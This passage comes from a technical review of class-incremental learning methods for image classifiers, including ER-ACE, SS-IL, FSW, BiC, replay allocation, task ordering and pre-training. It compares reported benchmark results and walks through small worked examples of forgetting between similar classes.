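Both methods help "man" the most, because the push they remove was strongest for that class. They don't rely on a similarity score, so they cannot pick the wrong classes to protect. But the logit of "woman" still rises, even on photographs of men, because men and women have overlapping features. Shielding therefore removes the damage from confusion but only part of the damage from overlap.

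Tamajo and colleagues define new-class interference so that it is exactly zero when the new images produce no gradient for an old class's weights. Their re-runs also suggested that this interference makes exemplars less representative, so shielding the weights from that gradient might also help keep exemplars representative. Caccia and colleagues found some support for this. ER-ACE kept the features of stored and held-out images of the same class closer together than ordinary replay did, especially for older tasks.

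### What ER-ACE gains and what it needs

Caccia and colleagues designed ER-ACE for online learning, in which the network sees each image only once unless it is replayed from memory. Images enter the memory as they arrive. They divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and measured final accuracy over ten runs. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the images.

| Memory per class | Replay | ER-ACE | Replay with augmentation | ER-ACE with augmentation |
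|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 35.6% | 28.4% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 26.7% | 42.6% | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 52.2% | 49.4% | 53.7% |

With 20 exemplars per class, ER-ACE raised accuracy by 15.9 points without data augmentation but only 3.1 points with it. Augmentation is standard in image training, so the smaller gain is a better guide to what a developer would see. On CIFAR-100, split into 20 tasks of five classes each, ER-ACE raised accuracy from 19.8% to 25.8% with 100 exemplars per class. It learned new classes more slowly than ordinary replay but still reached reasonable accuracy on them.

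The loss has a weakness when classes arrive one at a time. If "woman" is the only new class in a batch, the softmax over new classes gives it a probability of 100% whatever its logit is, so the loss is zero and the network learns nothing from the new photographs. It can learn "woman" only when it replays photographs of women from memory, because the softmax for replayed photographs includes all the other classes.

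In the usual class-incremental setting, however, the memory holds only old classes until the step ends. The exemplars would push the logit of "woman" down, and nothing would push it up. Even with several new classes, the loss would not lower the logit of "man" on photographs of women. A developer who uses ER-ACE in this setting should therefore add some new images to the replay memory at the start of the step.

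### Separating the softmax completely

SS-IL also leaves the new classes out of the softmax for exemplars, so the classification loss never compares an old class with a new one. It fixes the number of exemplars in each batch and adds a distillation loss that trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, separately for each earlier task. Ahn and colleagues separate the tasks because the old network already favours the most recent task it learned, and copying its outputs across all old classes would preserve that bias.

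On ImageNet, in ten steps of 100 classes with 10,000 exemplars in total, SS-IL had an average accuracy of 64.5%, compared with 45.8% for plain replay. Another experiment, with 20,000 exemplars, shows how much each part contributes:

| Training | No distillation | Distillation by task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 53.6% | 56.8% |
| Separated softmax and fixed batches | 59.3% | 65.3% |

Separating the softmax helps with or without distillation. The gain appears to come from more than correcting the shortage of old images. When Caccia and colleagues tested SS-IL in a stream with equal numbers of images from every class, it still reached 30.3% on CIFAR-10 with 20 exemplars per class, against 21.0% for ordinary replay.

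In online training, SS-IL did worse than random guessing on the newest classes because it had no loss that taught the network to tell them from earlier ones. Its good results on ImageNet came from 100 passes through each step's data, which apparently made the separately trained logits comparable enough. Even so, SS-IL seems a poor choice for "apple" and "pear" in the six-class example, where the network had never learned to tell the two apart.

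Neither study shows what happened to the most vulnerable old classes. Ahn and colleagues show confusion matrices with a more even spread of predictions, but the matrices group classes by task, which hides any differences between classes that arrived together.

### Newer versions of the mask

Researchers still use and modify these masks. *Beyond Class Marginals* (2026) measured the effect of ER-ACE's mask by removing it, and found that the mask added 5.39 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.16 on Tiny-ImageNet. Balanced replay, which draws exemplars evenly from all classes instead of at random from the memory, added 2.26 points on CIFAR-100 with the mask and nothing without it. This pattern did not hold in general for other replay methods.

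Other versions mask different classes. *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (2026) masks every class absent from the current batch, a rule that *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) calls the labels trick. Under this rule, "man" would lose its protection whenever a batch of new images and exemplars contained a photograph of a man. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) covers data streams in which new images of old classes keep arriving. It calls ER-ACE's mask conservative and lets old and new classes adapt together, which makes sense when the old images are not just a few memorised exemplars.

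*Learning to Curate What You Generate for Generalizable Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) combines a mask with a margin, for new classes that have only a few images each. The mask removes old classes from the loss on new images. A second penalty uses synthetic examples of old classes:

penalty = max(0, highest new-class logit − logit of the correct old class + δ)

The penalty is zero only if the correct old class scores at least δ higher than every new class. This fills a gap in SS-IL by making the network compare old classes with new ones again. The penalty also resembles LUCIR's margin loss, but synthetic examples could cover more of an old class than a few stored photographs if they are varied enough.

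### Giving new images different weights

Instead of changing which classes compete, a developer can reduce the influence of the new images that do the most harm. Park and colleagues do this with fairness-aware sample weighting, or FSW. It builds on their estimate that an update raises the loss on an old class when its gradient opposes that of the class. Each of the n new images gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the predicted loss on class y is:

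predicted loss on y = current loss on y − α × g_y · (1/n) Σ_i w_i g_i

Here g_y is the average gradient for class y, g_i is the gradient for new image i, and α sets the size of the predicted update. FSW chooses the weights that minimise:

average over all classes of |predicted loss on y − mean predicted loss| + λ × average predicted loss on the new classes

The first part measures how unequal the classes are, and the second keeps the network learning the new classes. Every predicted loss is a linear function of the weights. The absolute values are not linear, but FSW can replace each one with an extra variable that must be at least as large as both the difference and its negative. The problem then becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

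Suppose there are only two classes, "man" and "woman", both with a loss of 1, and two new photographs of women. At full weight, the first photograph would raise the loss on "man" by 0.10 and lower the loss on "woman" by 0.15. The second would raise the loss on "man" by 0.01 and lower the loss on "woman" by 0.10. With two classes, the inequality term is half the gap between their losses, so the first photograph adds 0.125 to it and the second adds 0.055. FSW uses the first photograph only if 0.15λ exceeds 0.125, so λ must be above 0.83. It uses the second if λ is above 0.55. If λ is below 0.55, FSW rejects both photographs and the model learns nothing about women.

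The weights in this example are always 0 or 1, except at the two thresholds. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice: most weights were close to 0 or 1, and FSW discarded many new images. To save time, FSW computes gradients only for the output layer and solves the program once per pass through the data. The computation grows with the square of the number of new images. With about 12,000 images, each solution took a few seconds and the whole run took a few minutes.

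### How FSW compares with other methods

Park and colleagues measured how evenly errors are spread across classes using error-rate disparity, the average difference between each class's error rate and the overall error rate. They split MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, into five tasks of two classes each, with 32 exemplars per class, and averaged the results over the five tasks.

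| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST disparity | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 98.9% | 0.003 | 92.1% | 0.024 |
| FSW | 92.5% | 0.032 | 82.4% | 0.039 |
| OCS | 92.9% | 0.040 | 79.9% | 0.109 |
| iCaRL | 91.8% | 0.048 | 85.2% | 0.047 |
| WA | 91.1% | 0.052 | 80.9% | 0.088 |
| CLAD | 83.5% | 0.099 | 78.2% | 0.118 |

(OCS selects varied and representative exemplars, and WA corrects the output layer.)

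FSW has the lowest disparity of the incremental methods on both datasets. On MNIST, its accuracy is within half a point of the best, but on Fashion-MNIST it is 2.8 points less accurate than iCaRL and its disparity is only slightly lower. Removing only the weighting on MNIST lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 91.2% and raised disparity from 0.032 to 0.051. This is the clearest evidence that the weighting makes errors more even without lowering average accuracy.

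The poor result for CLAD deserves less weight because MNIST never has more than eight old classes during a step, and 10% of eight is less than one class, so CLAD had almost nothing to choose from. The network was also very small, with two layers of 256 units. Park and colleagues tested FSW with a pre-trained language model on a larger collection of 253,000 biographies, but to study differences between men and women within occupations. They did not test it on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, where Tamajo and colleagues measured large differences between old classes.

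Error-rate disparity can also be low when one class does much worse than the rest. If nine classes have the same error rate and the tenth's is 18 percentage points higher, the disparity is only about 0.032. The measure also includes new classes, so it can improve when the network learns them less well. FSW is the only remedy here with direct evidence of more equal accuracy, but that evidence does not show how well the network did on the worst old class.

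FSW also calculates the losses and gradients for old classes from their exemplars, so it will treat "man" as safe once the network has memorised its 32 photographs of men. A developer could reduce this problem by calculating these from held-out images instead.

### Why one correction for all new classes is not enough

A simpler approach leaves the training alone and corrects the output layer afterwards. In BiC, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, introduced, old logits stay the same and every new logit changes by the same formula:

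corrected new logit = α × original logit + β

BiC fits α and β on a small balanced set of images that it keeps out of the main training. WA, short for weight aligning, needs no such set. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning*, multiply all new weight vectors by one factor:

γ = average length of the old weight vectors / average length of the new weight vectors

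Both methods counter task-recency bias, and they can raise average accuracy considerably. On ImageNet with ten steps, BiC's average accuracy was 11.1 points higher than that of EEIL, an earlier replay method. But the correction depends only on the new class's logit and not on which old class is at risk. The following invented example multiplies all new logits by 0.8:

| True class | Its logit | Strongest rival | Answer before | Answer after |
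|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 4.0 | woman, 6.5 → 5.2 | woman | woman |
| bus | 4.0 | pear, 4.6 → 3.7 | pear | bus |
| woman | 5.0 → 4.0 | man, 4.5 | woman | man |

With the correction, the photograph of a bus, which was narrowly misclassified, is classified correctly, but the photograph of a man is still misclassified. Correcting that one would take a factor below 0.62, and many more photographs of women would then be classified as "man". A shared correction may still help some vulnerable classes if many of their images are narrowly misclassified, but it cannot help "man" without also changing the result for every other class that competes with "woman".

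No scaling of the new logits can correct confusions between old classes, because the old logits stay in the same order. An image of a man that scores higher for "boy" than for "man" will still be misclassified. Zhao and colleagues counted such errors before applying WA, in a network that had learned CIFAR-100 in five steps of 20 classes with replay and distillation. Of 8,000 test images from old classes, the network labelled 4,314 as new classes and 1,012 as the wrong old class.

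Wu and colleagues blamed poor results on the combination of too few old images and a growing number of similar classes. They argued that the boundary between two similar classes shifts easily in favour of the one with more images, so the network assigns it some of the other's images. They shared α and β because fitting two numbers takes little data. On CIFAR-100 they kept 2,000 exemplars in total and set aside a tenth of them for this fitting. With 80 old classes, that leaves two or three images per class, far too few to fit a separate correction for a class such as "man".

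Later versions are more flexible but still correct classes in groups. *Dataset Knowledge Transfer for Class-Incremental Learning without Memory* (2021) fits a separate α and β for the classes of each earlier step, so it can treat first-step and second-step classes differently, but not "man" and "bus" if they arrived together. *Free-Flow Class-Incremental Learning* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strength of WA depend on how many classes arrive. With only one or two new classes, the average length of their weight vectors is unreliable, so the method moves γ closer to 1, but all the new classes in a step still share one factor. *DLER* (2026) criticises earlier corrections for relying on clear boundaries between old and new classes and for offering little control over the strength of the correction, but it also tries to balance old and new classes as groups.

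### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on where the network loses accuracy, how the data arrive and how much the new classes can afford to lose.

| Remedy | Worth trying when | Main cost or risk for new classes | Evidence for the worst-hit old classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAD | Memory is small and a few old classes closely resemble new ones | Less freedom in placing their features | Average accuracy only |
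| LUCIR's margin loss | Exemplars themselves are close to new classes | Lower logits on borderline images | Forgetting stayed uneven under LUCIR |
| ER-ACE | Images arrive in a stream and several new classes come together | Slower learning, and none from a batch with one new class unless replay includes it | Average accuracy only |
| SS-IL | Steps are large and the network can train on them many times | Weak separation from similar old classes | More even results between tasks, not classes |
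| FSW | Equal accuracy matters and the number of new images is modest | Many images go unused | Lower average disparity on small datasets |
| BiC or WA | Most old classes lose images to the new ones | Borderline images switch to old classes | Same correction whichever old class is at risk |

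## Changing replay, class order or the starting network

A developer can also protect "man" without altering the loss, by changing replay, the class order or the starting network. Replay is the easiest to change, but the developer has to choose the exemplars at the end of one step and decide how often to replay them during the next.

### How many exemplars to keep

Most methods keep the same number of exemplars for every class. A good reason for this, given in the segmentation paper *SSUL* (2021), is that a small memory filled at random can end up with mostly images of people and cars and none of a rarer class such as "TV". *ACIL* (2026) also chooses which new images people should label, but it still divides its budget equally between classes.

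Equal allocation has two common versions. One keeps 20 exemplars per class, and the other divides a fixed total of 2,000 among the classes seen so far, which gives 40 each for 50 classes and 20 each for 100. *S2IL* (2025) compared them in eight settings on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The fixed total was better in all eight, but by at most 0.61 points.

Tamajo and colleagues showed that storing the same number of images for every class does not protect all classes equally. The obvious alternative is to store more images of vulnerable classes, but a class's vulnerability depends partly on which classes arrive next. Suppose there is room for 40 stored images of "man" and "bus" together, and that a class with k stored images loses 400/k points if a similar class arrives next and 40/k points if none does. The table gives the combined loss for the two classes.

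| Exemplars kept | If "woman" is next | If "train" is next |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of "man", 20 of "bus" | 22 points | 22 points |
| 30 of "man", 10 of "bus" | 17 points | 41 points |

A correct guess saves about 5 points and a wrong one loses about 19, so favouring "man" helps on average only if the developer is at least 81% sure that "woman" will come first. The loss is larger than the gain because each additional exemplar helps less than the one before. The made-up formula exaggerates this effect, but it also occurs in practice. In the survey *Class-incremental learning*, going from 10 to 20 exemplars per class raised BiC's average accuracy by 6.2 points, and the gains beyond 20 were small relative to the extra storage.

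One reason to keep more exemplars of some classes, regardless of which class comes next, is that the same number of exemplars can represent some classes less accurately than others. In the earlier example, with 20 exemplars each of houses and oranges, the squared error is nine times as large for houses. Keeping 36 houses and 4 oranges would make the two errors equal without changing their sum. Keeping 30 houses and 10 oranges would make the sum as small as possible, 20% lower. But these figures are based on the gradients at the time of storage, and new classes can change how well exemplars represent their class.

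A developer who will still have the full old data when the next classes become known can wait until then to choose the exemplars. Otherwise, it is safer to store the same number of exemplars for each class and vary how often the network replays each class.

### Replaying similar classes more often

When a step begins, the developer knows the new classes and can replay old classes similar to them more often. Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton (2022), in *Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning*, tested this on networks that learned one new class at a time. They measured the cosine similarity between the average features of the new class and those of each old class, then sampled images from each old class in proportion to its similarity.

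In one experiment, a network learned eight CIFAR-10 classes and then "cat". The old classes similar to "cat" were the five other animals, and the different ones were planes, ships and trucks. Each pass through the data used 2,400 images, except in the comparison with all 45,000.

| Images in each pass | "Cat" | Similar old classes | Different old classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45,000 | 78.9% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
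| Equal numbers of all nine classes | 64.0% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| More cats, equal numbers of old classes | 79.5% | 75.6% | 93.3% |
| More cats, old classes by similarity | 79.2% | 87.3% | 93.6% |

Replay by similarity matched training on all the images. With equal replay of the old classes and the same number of cat images, accuracy on the other animals was almost 12 points lower. On CIFAR-100, a network that knew 90 classes learned "train". Its accuracy on similar old classes was 75.3% with replay by similarity and 58.3% with equal replay, while its accuracy on dissimilar classes hardly differed between the two methods.

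The second row of the table shows that equal replay protected the other animals well when there were no extra cats, but the network then learned "cat" poorly. With 720 cats per pass, equal replay used 210 images of each old class, while replay by similarity used 575 images of dogs. The benefit of replay by similarity may therefore come largely from keeping the numbers of cats and dogs close, which stops the boundary between them from shifting towards dogs.

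This is some of the clearest evidence that a remedy can help the old classes most at risk. However, Saxena and colleagues drew the old images from the full training data, so they tested how often to replay a class but not how to manage with only 20 exemplars. Replaying the same 20 photographs of men three times as often might mainly help the network memorise them.

### Following the damage during training

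Similarity is only a forecast, and once training is under way the developer can measure the damage itself. In 2019, Aljundi and colleagues introduced maximally interfered retrieval, which does this for individual exemplars. The training program makes a trial update on the new images alone and calculates, for a random selection of exemplars:

interference score = loss after the trial update − loss before it

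The program then undoes the update and replays the exemplars with the highest scores. In the earlier example with two old classes, the first update raises the loss on an image of A by 0.31 and on an image of B by 0.03, so the program would replay the image of A.

A newer version follows whole classes over a longer period. Anwar and colleagues track a score for each class, such as its average loss or a rank score, and fit a straight line to the last ten passes through the data. Classes that are getting worse faster receive more replay:

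share of replay for class c = exp(γ d_c) / Σ_j exp(γ d_j)

Here d_c is how fast class c is getting worse, and γ is 2. The printed formula uses the slope of the score, so it needs a minus sign for scores that fall as a class gets worse. They compared this method with uniform replay on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks and Tiny-ImageNet split into ten. The log-rank score is a rank score that gives less weight to differences among low ranks.

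| Replay | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 forgetting | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 36.3% | 53.2% | 23.7% | 55.0% |
| Trend in log-rank score | 41.7% | 44.5% | 24.7% | 47.3% |
| Trend in loss | 41.4% | 43.7% | 24.0% | 46.2% |
| Trend in accuracy | 37.8% | 50.7% | 24.3% | 49.1% |

Using the plain loss to guide replay worked about as well as using the new score, so a developer needs no special metric. Accuracy is a poor guide over short periods because it changes only when the network's predicted class for an image changes. When the trend covered three passes, replay guided by accuracy reached a final accuracy of 34.8%, below uniform replay, while replay guided by the loss reached 41.1%.

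On Tiny-ImageNet, forgetting fell by almost 8 points but accuracy rose by only 1, probably because the network learned new classes less well. If the forgetting figure is the average drop over all tasks but the last, average accuracy on a task just after learning it fell from about 73% to 67%. On CIFAR-100, the same estimate gives a fall of less than 2 points, so most of the improvement there came from remembering old classes better.

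It is less clear that the trend itself produced the gain. Even when a class's score falls quickly, by 0.05 in each pass, the formula gives it only about 10% more replay than a stable class. A comparison with randomly shuffled class weights would show whether it matters which classes get more replay.

Anwar and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, giving exemplars with poor scores more weight in the loss. The best version raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.65 points, and several versions lowered it.

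Like FSW, both approaches can treat a class as safe once the network has memorised its exemplars, so a developer should calculate the scores on held-out images instead. The published results are averages over all classes, so they do not show whether the worst-hit classes gained the most.

### Choosing the order of the classes

Li and Hiratani (2025), in *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks*, looked for the order that leaves the lowest total error after the last task. Their theory covers a linear model without replay. In its simplest form, every task has the same correct output, say 1, and whatever the model learns on one task carries over to another in proportion to their similarity:

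correction learned on task t = 1 − Σ_{earlier tasks s} (correction from s × similarity of s and t)

final output on task t = Σ_{all tasks s} (correction from s × similarity of s and t)

Suppose the similarity is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. In the order A, B, C, the model first learns a correction of 1 on A. This gives an output of 0.5 on B, so training on B adds only the missing 0.5, and training on C then adds another 0.5. These later corrections also raise the output on A to 1.38.

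| Order | Output on A | Output on B | Output on C | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| A, C, B | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.07 |

The last order has a third of the error of the others, and it follows both of the rules that Li and Hiratani derive:

- **Periphery to core:** start with the least typical tasks and end with the one most like the rest, here B.
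- **Longest path:** make each task as different as possible from the one before it.

With five tasks in a similar chain, the worst order had about seven times the error of the best.

To apply the rules to images, Li and Hiratani train one network on each task and test it on the others without further training:

similarity of A and B = 1 − ½ [√(error on B after learning A / chance error on B) + √(error on A after learning B / chance error on A)]

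If the two ratios are 0.64 and 0.81, the similarity is 1 − ½(√0.64 + √0.81), or 0.15. For seven tasks, this method takes seven training runs, whereas trying every order would take 5,040.

They tested the rules on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with five tasks of two classes each. Both rules beat random orders and the opposite rules on all three datasets, and the first rule was slightly better on average.

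The second rule seems to contradict the test of all 90 orders of six classes, in which final accuracy was usually higher when neighbouring tasks were similar. However, that test also changed which classes shared a task, while Li and Hiratani changed only the order of the tasks, so their comparison is cleaner. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* also supports the rule, reporting that networks learn a dissimilar task more slowly but with less interference.

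The rules may still not help "man", because Li and Hiratani tested them in the task-incremental setting. Their measure of similarity also depends on the labels, not just on how alike the images look. If one task separates cats from ships and another separates frogs from trucks, a network trained on the first can do well on the second only if frogs share an output with cats. Swapping the labels of frogs and trucks would make the tasks dissimilar without changing the images.

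Developers often can't control the order of classes, because they add a class when customers ask for it or a new product appears. A developer who has all the data in advance can usually train on everything jointly, which avoids the problem. The order becomes a choice when joint training takes too many resources, or when a class can wait. Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, describe another case, active learning, where the system selects the data it will learn from next.

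### Putting similar classes in different groups

Even with no control over the order, a developer can decide which classes share a classifier. Lai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning*, introduce a method called GDDSG that keeps similar classes apart. It uses a frozen pre-trained network and works as follows:

1. Calculate the average features of each new class and the average distance of its images from that point.
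2. Treat two classes as similar if their averages are no further apart than the larger of their two average distances.
3. Add a new class to an existing group only if it is dissimilar to every class in the group.
4. Draw a graph of the remaining classes, with a line between each similar pair. Starting with the class that has the most lines, give each class the first colour that none of its neighbours has. Each colour becomes a new group.
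5. Train a separate classifier for each group.

Suppose photographs of men lie 5 units from their average and photographs of women lie 6 units from theirs. If the two averages are 4 units apart, "man" and "woman" count as similar and go into different groups. If "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" are all similar to each other, they need four groups, but "bus" can join any of them.

At test time, a second model uses the distances from an image to the class averages to pick a group, and that group's classifier then picks the class. The table shows results with ten tasks per dataset. RanPAC uses a pre-trained network without grouping. Forgetting is the average drop in percentage points.

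| Dataset | RanPAC accuracy | RanPAC forgetting | GDDSG accuracy | GDDSG forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.5% | 3.5 | 94.0% | 0.8 |
| Birds (CUB-200) | 89.2% | 3.9 | 91.6% | 1.9 |
| Dogs (Stanford Dogs) | 85.4% | 5.8 | 92.6% | 1.4 |
| OmniBenchmark | 78.9% | 7.6 | 87.3% | 1.0 |

These gains are large, but the grouping shifts the hard decision to the model that picks the group. A group that contains "man" but no similar class is easy to classify, and Lai and colleagues report accuracies of nearly 100% within a group. The model that picks the group, however, has to distinguish men from women, because a photograph of a man sent to the group with "woman" cannot be classified correctly. A confusion matrix for individual classes would show these errors, but the published results are averages.

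The method also depends heavily on the pre-trained network. On CIFAR-100, it needed 7 groups with a vision transformer and reached 94.0%. With ResNet-18, a smaller network, many more classes counted as similar, and the method needed 34 groups and reached 81.0%. On the birds, it reached only 51.4% with ResNet-18, and forgetting rose to 18.3 points.

### Pre-training and class overlap

A better starting network can make classes less alike before training begins. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pre-trained networks of different sizes on about 14 million images in some 26,000 categories. They then trained each network on two tasks in turn, each with five CIFAR-10 classes. A transformer with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first task, while one with 86.7 million lost less than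 0.5%.

Larger ResNets trained from scratch forgot about as much as smaller ones, so size alone did not help. Pre-trained networks forgot less than networks trained from scratch, even when the researchers stopped training the pre-trained ones early so that they did no better on the first task. Better initial learning therefore does not explain the difference.

The networks' features offer a partial explanation for the reduced forgetting. The researchers measured trace overlap between classes from different tasks. This measure is close to 0 when two classes have nearly unrelated features. It averaged 0.907 in a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 in a pre-trained network of the same kind. Among pre-trained networks, larger ones had less overlap. CIFAR-10 resembles parts of the pre-training data, so the networks may already have learned similar classes. However, larger networks also forgot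 less on house numbers, which were not in that data.

Most of these experiments used separate output layers, which greatly reduces forgetting. When the largest transformer learned CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, it lost an average of 1.8% per task and never more than 2.9%. In the GDDSG experiments, a transformer of the same size lost 31 points when it was simply fine-tuned on ten CIFAR-100 tasks in the class-incremental setting. The training details differed, but pre-training clearly does not remove the competition between classes in a shared output layer.

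Later work also suggests that the benefit of larger networks is limited. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites evidence that longer training can cancel it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning language models of several sizes on science questions. The larger models started out more capable, but at every size, high accuracy on the new task came with substantial losses on earlier ones.

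### What frozen features leave unsolved

Freezing the pre-trained network goes further, because the features of old images then cannot change. SimpleCIL, one of the methods in the GDDSG comparison, assigns each image to the class with the most similar average features. Adding the class "woman" does not change the features or the average of "man". The order in which classes are added does not affect the final classifier either.

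SimpleCIL's measured forgetting was still 7.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.9 on the birds. Since nothing about the old classes had changed, the loss must come from having more classes to choose from. Some photographs of men, for example, are closer to the average for "woman" than to the average for "man".

A simple calculation shows how uneven this effect can be across classes. Suppose the features of images of men are normally distributed along a line. If the average for "woman" is two standard deviations from the average for "man", about 16% of the images of men lie beyond the halfway point between them. If it is four standard deviations away, about 2% do. For "bus", which might be eight away, almost none do. An average loss of 7 points could therefore consist of large losses in a few classes that closely resemble another class and very little loss in the rest.

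More replay cannot fix this, because training cannot add a missing distinction to frozen features. The developer would need to use a stronger pre-trained network or unfreeze part of this one, and unfreezing brings back the risk of drift.

The GDDSG comparison does not report accuracy for individual classes, so it cannot show how uneven these losses are. A developer can check by comparing each class's accuracy with its accuracy under joint training on the same frozen features. If "man" scores no better under joint training, the features are limiting its accuracy, and a different way of adding classes will not help.

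### Starting a new class from similar old ones

*SELECT*, the segmentation method from August 2026, sets the starting weights of a new class using similar old classes. It runs images of the new object, with everything else masked out, through the old network and picks the old class whose internal representation changes least. The new class then starts from a weighted average of the representations of the old classes picked often enough.

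In the main test, a network learned 15 classes of objects and then five more, one at a time. Scores are mean intersection over union.

| Starting point | First 15 classes | Five new classes | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilar old classes | 78.5% | 36.6% | 71.5% |
| Similar old classes | 83.3% | 72.0% | 80.5% |

Starting the new classes from similar old ones worked much better for the new classes, and the old ones did better too. But this works only with safeguards, because the network can't at first tell a new class from the old one it copies. If the output weights for "woman" were copied from those for "man", the two classes would have the same logit on every photograph, so "man" would have no lead over "woman" before training began.

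*SELECT* therefore adds a little random noise to the starting point and penalises the new class for staying too close to its sources. Unusually, it also reports scores for individual classes, which show how badly simpler versions can fail:

| Starting point | Aeroplane | Boat | Cow | Average of first 15 | Sheep (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the most similar class | 0.0% | 19.7% | 53.3% | 69.0% | 55.8% |
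| Plain average of similar classes, with noise | 89.6% | 77.1% | 4.4% | 75.1% | 0.0% |
| Weighted average, without noise | 16.0% | 80.1% | 48.5% | 73.7% | 9.3% |
| Weighted average, with noise | 93.7% | 81.4% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 89.0% |

In the second row, the network has almost completely lost cows, yet the average for the old classes is still 75.1%.

The role of the noise is less certain than the table suggests. With the published settings, its standard deviation is only about 0.005 for each number in the representation, yet the score for aeroplanes is 93.7% with noise and 16.0% without it. Such a small change could matter if it separates two nearly identical starting points. The difference could also arise because results for single classes vary widely between runs, and the table gives only one figure for each. Developers who try this approach should repeat the training with several seeds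 and check the source classes first.
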